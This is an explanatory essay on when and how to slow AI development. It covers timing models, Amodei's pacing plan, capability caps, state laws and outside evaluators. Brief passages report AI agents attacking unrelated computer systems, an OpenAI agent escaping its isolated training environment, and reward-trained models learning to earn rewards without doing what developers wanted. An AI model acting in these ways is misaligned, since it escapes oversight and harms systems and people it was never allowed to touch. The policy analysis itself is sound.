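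| All future people | Value falls by 1 percent for each year of waiting | About 1 point |

Nobody can estimate a policy's effect to within a ten-millionth of a percentage point. So for someone who counts all future people equally, the decision depends almost entirely on whether a delay reduces the risk at all, and hardly on the size of the benefits.

### Bostrom's case for speed

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates when to launch superintelligence if only existing people count. His conclusions favour speed much more than *Astronomical Waste* did, but they rest on different premises. The earlier paper had already said that someone who cares only about existing people should give weight to speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom has left the question of how to count future generations for later work.

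He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

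which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long it would be best to wait, and the table gives some of its results before any discounting.

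| Yearly fall in risk, relative to its current level | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

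In this model, waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if research progresses very fast. Discounting future years makes people more cautious about risking the years they already have. With an initial risk of 50 percent and no safety progress, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

The waiting times also depend on how fast people die while they wait. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But deaths are concentrated in old age, and only about 0.75 percent of people currently die each year. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year removes 2 points of risk. At Bostrom's death rate, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and 80 percent of them would have survived a launch,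 so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about 2 points. At the actual death rate, it lowers it by only 0.6 points. Using 0.75 percent in his full model raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but 8 months is probably too short.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Economists have asked how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, say 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People should keep using AI as long as

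δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and raises consumption by 10 percent, so people should continue. If δ is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and they should stop at once.

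As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them and extra money matters less. How quickly this happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, which describes how much people benefit from a given level of consumption. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and a higher γ means that the value of extra consumption falls faster. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c. The value of a year of life, v(c), equals u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption.

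With δ at 1 percent, people should stop using AI when v reaches 10. Consumption, c, is 1 today. If γ is 1, then v = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction in that time. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. So two people who agree on all the facts about AI but have different values of γ can disagree by decades about how long to use it. Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up", so the stopping times are illustrations rather than advice.

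In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| What AI achieves | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because a lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom's tolerance for risk also comes mainly from longer lives, so anyone who thinks AI will make people rich but do little for ageing should accept much less risk than he does.

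Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, a pause was worthwhile in some cases where it had not been in the original.

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Delay can also give people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after learning that they harm education.

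A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output it would produce now is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with it:

αQ_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × L

Here Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α describes how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss L is the old technology's future output plus the new one's future damage, minus what the new one would still produce:

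L = Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

where d is the damage in that sector, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the rates at which the technologies improve.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability that the new technology can cause a disaster starts at 20 percent. If it can, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Sectors with little potential for damage should adopt the technology first, and the others later, as this probability falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

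In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement can lead to slower adoption because they assume that a technology's power to do harm grows along with its usefulness. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate (ρ − g_N) is 1.4 percent in the slower case and 0.2 percent in the faster one. Dividing first-year damage by this gap makes permanent damage count for about 71 times its first-year amount in the slower case and 500 times in the faster one. The 60-year figure therefore depends on the discount rate being barely above the growth rate and on damage exceeding the technology's output. When damage is small, faster improvement leads to faster adoption.

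In this model, society also learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. That may be true of dangers researchers can find in a laboratory, but some problems appear only in use, like the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2024), Gans shows that faster adoption can be better if people learn from real use, especially when they can reverse it. In *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), a commentary in the Oman Observer, he recommends small experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit the damage.

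Companies have a reason to adopt a new technology sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman, who argue for delay, show that a government can improve on this outcome by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait.

### When does delay make AI safer?

The break-even rule is useful only if Δp is positive, but a delay can also increase risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of moving to a more capable one. Slowing development prolongs the first risk and does not by itself reduce the second. A delay lowers the total risk only if what people learn during it reduces later risk by more than the delay adds.

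Suppose the next generation of models carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and existing models carry a risk of 1.5 percent a year. If a year of safety research would reduce the next generation's risk by a twentieth, or 1 percentage point, waiting a year makes things worse. If it would reduce that risk by a quarter, or 5 points, waiting is clearly better. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about delay.

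The benefit of a delay also depends on what companies do with their computers in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, the computing power available to a company quadruples in a year. A company that starts a year late can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. In the scenario, this kind of delay can reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would get from AI over five years. These figures depend on assumed rates of learning. If the company used the spare computers only to serve customers, it would learn much less about safety.

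Bostrom expects a delay to be most useful after developers have built a highly capable system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly there. But he has to assume how fast the research would go, and in several of his scenarios progress slows sharply after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Many of his recommended pauses are exactly one of those lengths. His results follow from these assumptions, so they are not evidence that a few months would be enough.

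A delay by one developer may also let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose the leading company would run a 10 percent risk if it continued and an 8 percent risk if it waited a year, while its rival would run a 30 percent risk. If the wait gives the rival a 20 percent chance of getting there first, the overall risk becomes 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30, or 12.4 percent. Waiting reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is below about 1 in 11.

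A country that leads in AI may have more time before a rival catches up than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an AI Futures Project estimate that a country six months behind would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. This is because a follower gets much of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and has fewer left to learn from once the leader stops. But if the follower keeps racing, some domestic limits that make the leader's own models safer raise the risk for the world, because the follower can catch up just when the models are most dangerous. If both countries slow down, the leader doesn't have to give up its lead, but each country needs a way to tell whether the other is cheating.

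Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to backfire. It could come too early, so that people are unwilling to pause again when it would help more. It could exempt military projects, which might be more secretive. Chips and methods could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. These outcomes are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't assign them probabilities, and some depend on how governments design the pause.

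### Distribution, consent and other values

The effects of delay differ greatly between people. A 70-year-old has much more to lose from a year's wait than a 20-year-old, and Bostrom adds that sick or poor people have more to gain from a successful launch. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to about 4 percent, and someone with twice as much only about 0.8 percent. But these calculations assume that everyone gets the benefits. Many of the 170,000 people who die each day have illnesses that doctors in richer countries can already treat, so inventing a cure would not be enough to save them.

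The people who decide when to launch may also accept more risk than others would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept even more. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He doubts that most people would risk everyone's death for a much longer life, whatever the result of the calculation.

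Adding up life-years can also justify what most people would call murder. If a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is just tolerable in exchange for 1,400-year lives, then so is killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the rest those lives, because the average lifespan is the same. Almost nobody would accept that. Consent is a problem for delay as well as for risk, since a dying patient who wants AI to speed up the search for a cure has not agreed to wait. Requiring unanimity would in practice mean never building superintelligence, as Häggström accepts, and a majority vote would still impose the risk or the delay on the minority.

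People care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader mentioned wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in one they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and described his approach as one part of a more plausible, complex view. In all of these models, a future in which everyone is rich and healthy but nobody has any say in how society is run would count as a success.

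Someone who regards permanent disempowerment or value lock-in as a catastrophe should include it in V. A delay could then be worthwhile even if it had no effect on the risk of extinction, provided that voters and courts used the time to keep control over important decisions. But Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful apparatus of control and push society towards totalitarianism. If so, voters and courts could lose the control that the delay was meant to protect, and the calculation should include that loss.

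## Can AI development be slowed without being stopped?

A calculation can suggest that a delay is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how a company could wait without losing customers to its rivals, or how it could prove that it had waited. By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed in public that development should slow down, but disagreed about how to slow it.

### From a pause to pacing

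In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company that year. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the AI companies did not pause their work.

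Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so using them to study the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. But the 2023 letter proposed using the six months to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. Companies and governments are still working on such rules, so an earlier start might have helped even if researchers could have learned little from the models.

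*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is more modest. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't yet ask any company to slow down. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so some of them direct the work that the 2023 letter proposed pausing. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

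In September Amodei went further and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, as VandeHei and Allen report in *AI leaders beg* (2026), and Musk supported the general direction.

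Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would verify this. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might otherwise build it first.

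### Amodei's plan

The November essay outlines a federal law with five parts. One would require companies to assess the dangers of a new frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Internal use matters because a model the public never sees can still write a company's code and help design the next model.

Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would also test each model. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this to certifying aircraft and listed four dangers to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. But AI regulators would lack the kind of standards that aviation regulators have developed from decades of crashes. Eli Lifland of the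 AI Futures Project supports the power to block models in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but thinks disputes about when to use it are unavoidable.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with access much like an employee's. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could see how the company trains a model, which someone who tests only the finished model can't, and could notice if managers were ignoring their own safety rules. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

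A waiting period would target recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models, and a regulator could make the wait much longer. Companies have used AI for years in minor ways, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants a rule that permits this but stops models from building their successors without human understanding.

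The law would also limit the overall pace of progress. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless their developers have improved safety and security to match. Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe, but a cap becomes weaker as researchers learn to do more with the same chips.

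### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A 60-day wait before using each new model delays progress by much less than 60 days per model, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each model lets researchers do 20 percent more per day than the last. Without a wait, they do 144 days' worth of work, measured at the old speed, before the next model is ready. With a 60-day wait, they work at the old speed for half that time and do 132 days' worth. They can make up the difference in 10 days at the new speed. This delay recurs with each model and is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement.

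Lifland estimated the total effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest version of that model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
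|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Even the longer wait falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The estimates are very uncertain, and they don't confirm each other, because they come from the same group's modelling. They may also be too high, because Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

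### A limit on how capable AI becomes

A limit on speed alone would still allow AI to reach any level of capability eventually. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could not understand it.

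They suggest measuring progress towards a limit by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this about a week earlier, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

Suppose a model predicts the next three words of a document and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words that actually follow. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this number, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

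OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture what the model learns later from reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as solving a problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet GPT-4o scored 127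 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scored 142.5.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's scores also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the company's progress in that period.

Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model trained on rewards can learn to earn them without doing what its developers wanted. Companies could respond similarly to the cap, by pursuing kinds of progress it does not limit.

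A cap might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities improved 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. This suggests a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. But Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading companies, which would presumably put much more effort into reinforcement learning if they could not improve pretraining.

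Scores from different companies aren't comparable, because each tests its models on its own code. An outside body could test all models on the same hidden text and score them per character, which would remove some of the differences. Choosing the limit would be harder, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair for now, although Pachocki has since said that companies "must establish a stopping point".

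### What is already binding?

In the United States, neither plan is law. On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to its first deadlines.

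New York, California and Illinois have gone further. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) covers the Illinois law.

| Measure | Starts | What companies have to do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December; minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 | No |
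| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties, and undergo independent audits every year from 2028 | Yes |

None of these measures limits how fast a company can improve its models. The accord's deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue.

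The state laws could still help slow AI development indirectly. California can fine a company for breaking its own published safety framework, so if a company wrote a waiting period into its framework, the state could fine it for not waiting.

Amodei supported all three state laws as transparency measures and now wants stricter federal rules. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. However, a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws. The company called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

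### What companies have done voluntarily

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on the capabilities of later models. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

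Lifland's modelling suggests that the pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. But Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

In September, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models after one of its agents escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

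Both companies have also given outside evaluators access, with limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

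Commercial pressure limits what either company will do alone. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its investors want new models. If rivals agreed among themselves to hold back products, they might break antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved.

Amodei also relies on what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing makes others race too, although it could still set an example from second place.

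### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, believes Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry should not design its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company that invites evaluators can withdraw the invitation.

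Pay is another problem. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers around them may soon apply for the engineers' jobs. If the company's funders pay them well, they may be reluctant to criticise it. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

Amodei's proposed law would give evaluators legal backing but would not by itself solve the problem of pay. The main US regulator of national banks pays its examiners from fees it charges the banks, and senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. An AI regulator could do the same. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding is useful, but it doesn't test METR's independence much, because Amodei had already been warning about recursive self-improvement.

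David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, as they did on app developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that Sacks says the leading models use about 100 times as many. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he concedes that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

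A higher threshold would answer much of his objection, but it could become too lenient over time. If researchers needed only a third as much computing each year for the same performance, then in a little over four years a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations could match today's best. People can also download some smaller models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. With a cheap preliminary test for dangerous abilities, regulators could exempt most small companies without assuming that every small model is safe.

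### Is slowing down enough?

Some critics want a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

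Slowing AI development makes it safer only if developers can detect dangers in time to respond. Tests and evaluators are supposed to provide that warning. But if frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute has found, the warning may come too late even if development is slower.

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume only as fast as needed to keep China from winning. VandeHei and Allen report that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models entirely.

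Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small.

Venkatesh Rao supports pacing for a different reason. His essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) has the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if, for example, a disaster would delay AI more than caution does. Suppose a slowdown delays AI by six months, and a disaster would lead governments to ban development for ten years. Even someone who cared only about speed should accept the slowdown if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. American nuclear power provides some evidence for this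 view, since it nearly stopped growing after Three Mile Island, although the accident wasn't the only reason. But the argument justifies only slowdowns short enough to save time overall, and it would not persuade someone who cared only about speed to accept the slowdown of many years that Lifland wants.

### Verification, China and open models

Anthropic's 14-day wait would be hard to verify even with evaluators on site. It covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so evaluators would have to judge the purpose of each piece of work. If a new model fixes a security flaw in the company's training software and the fix also speeds up training, the company could call it security work. Evaluators could check records of which model did which task, but they would still need a rule for cases like this.

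Verifying an agreement between countries is harder. Amodei describes several possible agreements with China, the easiest of which would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

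Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War. Today they can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors inside could find out more, but each government might fear that they would steal secrets. In their statement, the employees ask for new tools partly because the technical means to pace development across countries don't exist yet.

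Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. These restrictions could preserve an American lead and give American companies time to be careful, but they could also make China suspect that a proposed slowdown was meant to keep it behind. If making AI safe takes only slightly longer than the current pace allows, the United States might be able to use its lead to slow down alone. But if it takes many years, as Lifland expects, the lead is far too short and an international agreement is probably necessary.

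Models that anyone can download complicate any slowdown. Suppose the best of these open models are six months behind the leading companies' models. If the leading companies slow to half speed and open developers don't, the gap closes in a year, or longer if open developers depend on the leaders' discoveries. As the gap shrank, society would get less warning of what open models will be able to do, and defenders would have less of a head start in finding software flaws. Slowing the leaders would not, however, make open models dangerous any sooner.

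A waiting period would not stop people from using a downloaded model in AI research. But only a few organisations have enough computers to turn that research into a frontier model. Limits on the largest training runs could therefore still slow AI development, if every country with data centres big enough for such runs enforced the limits.
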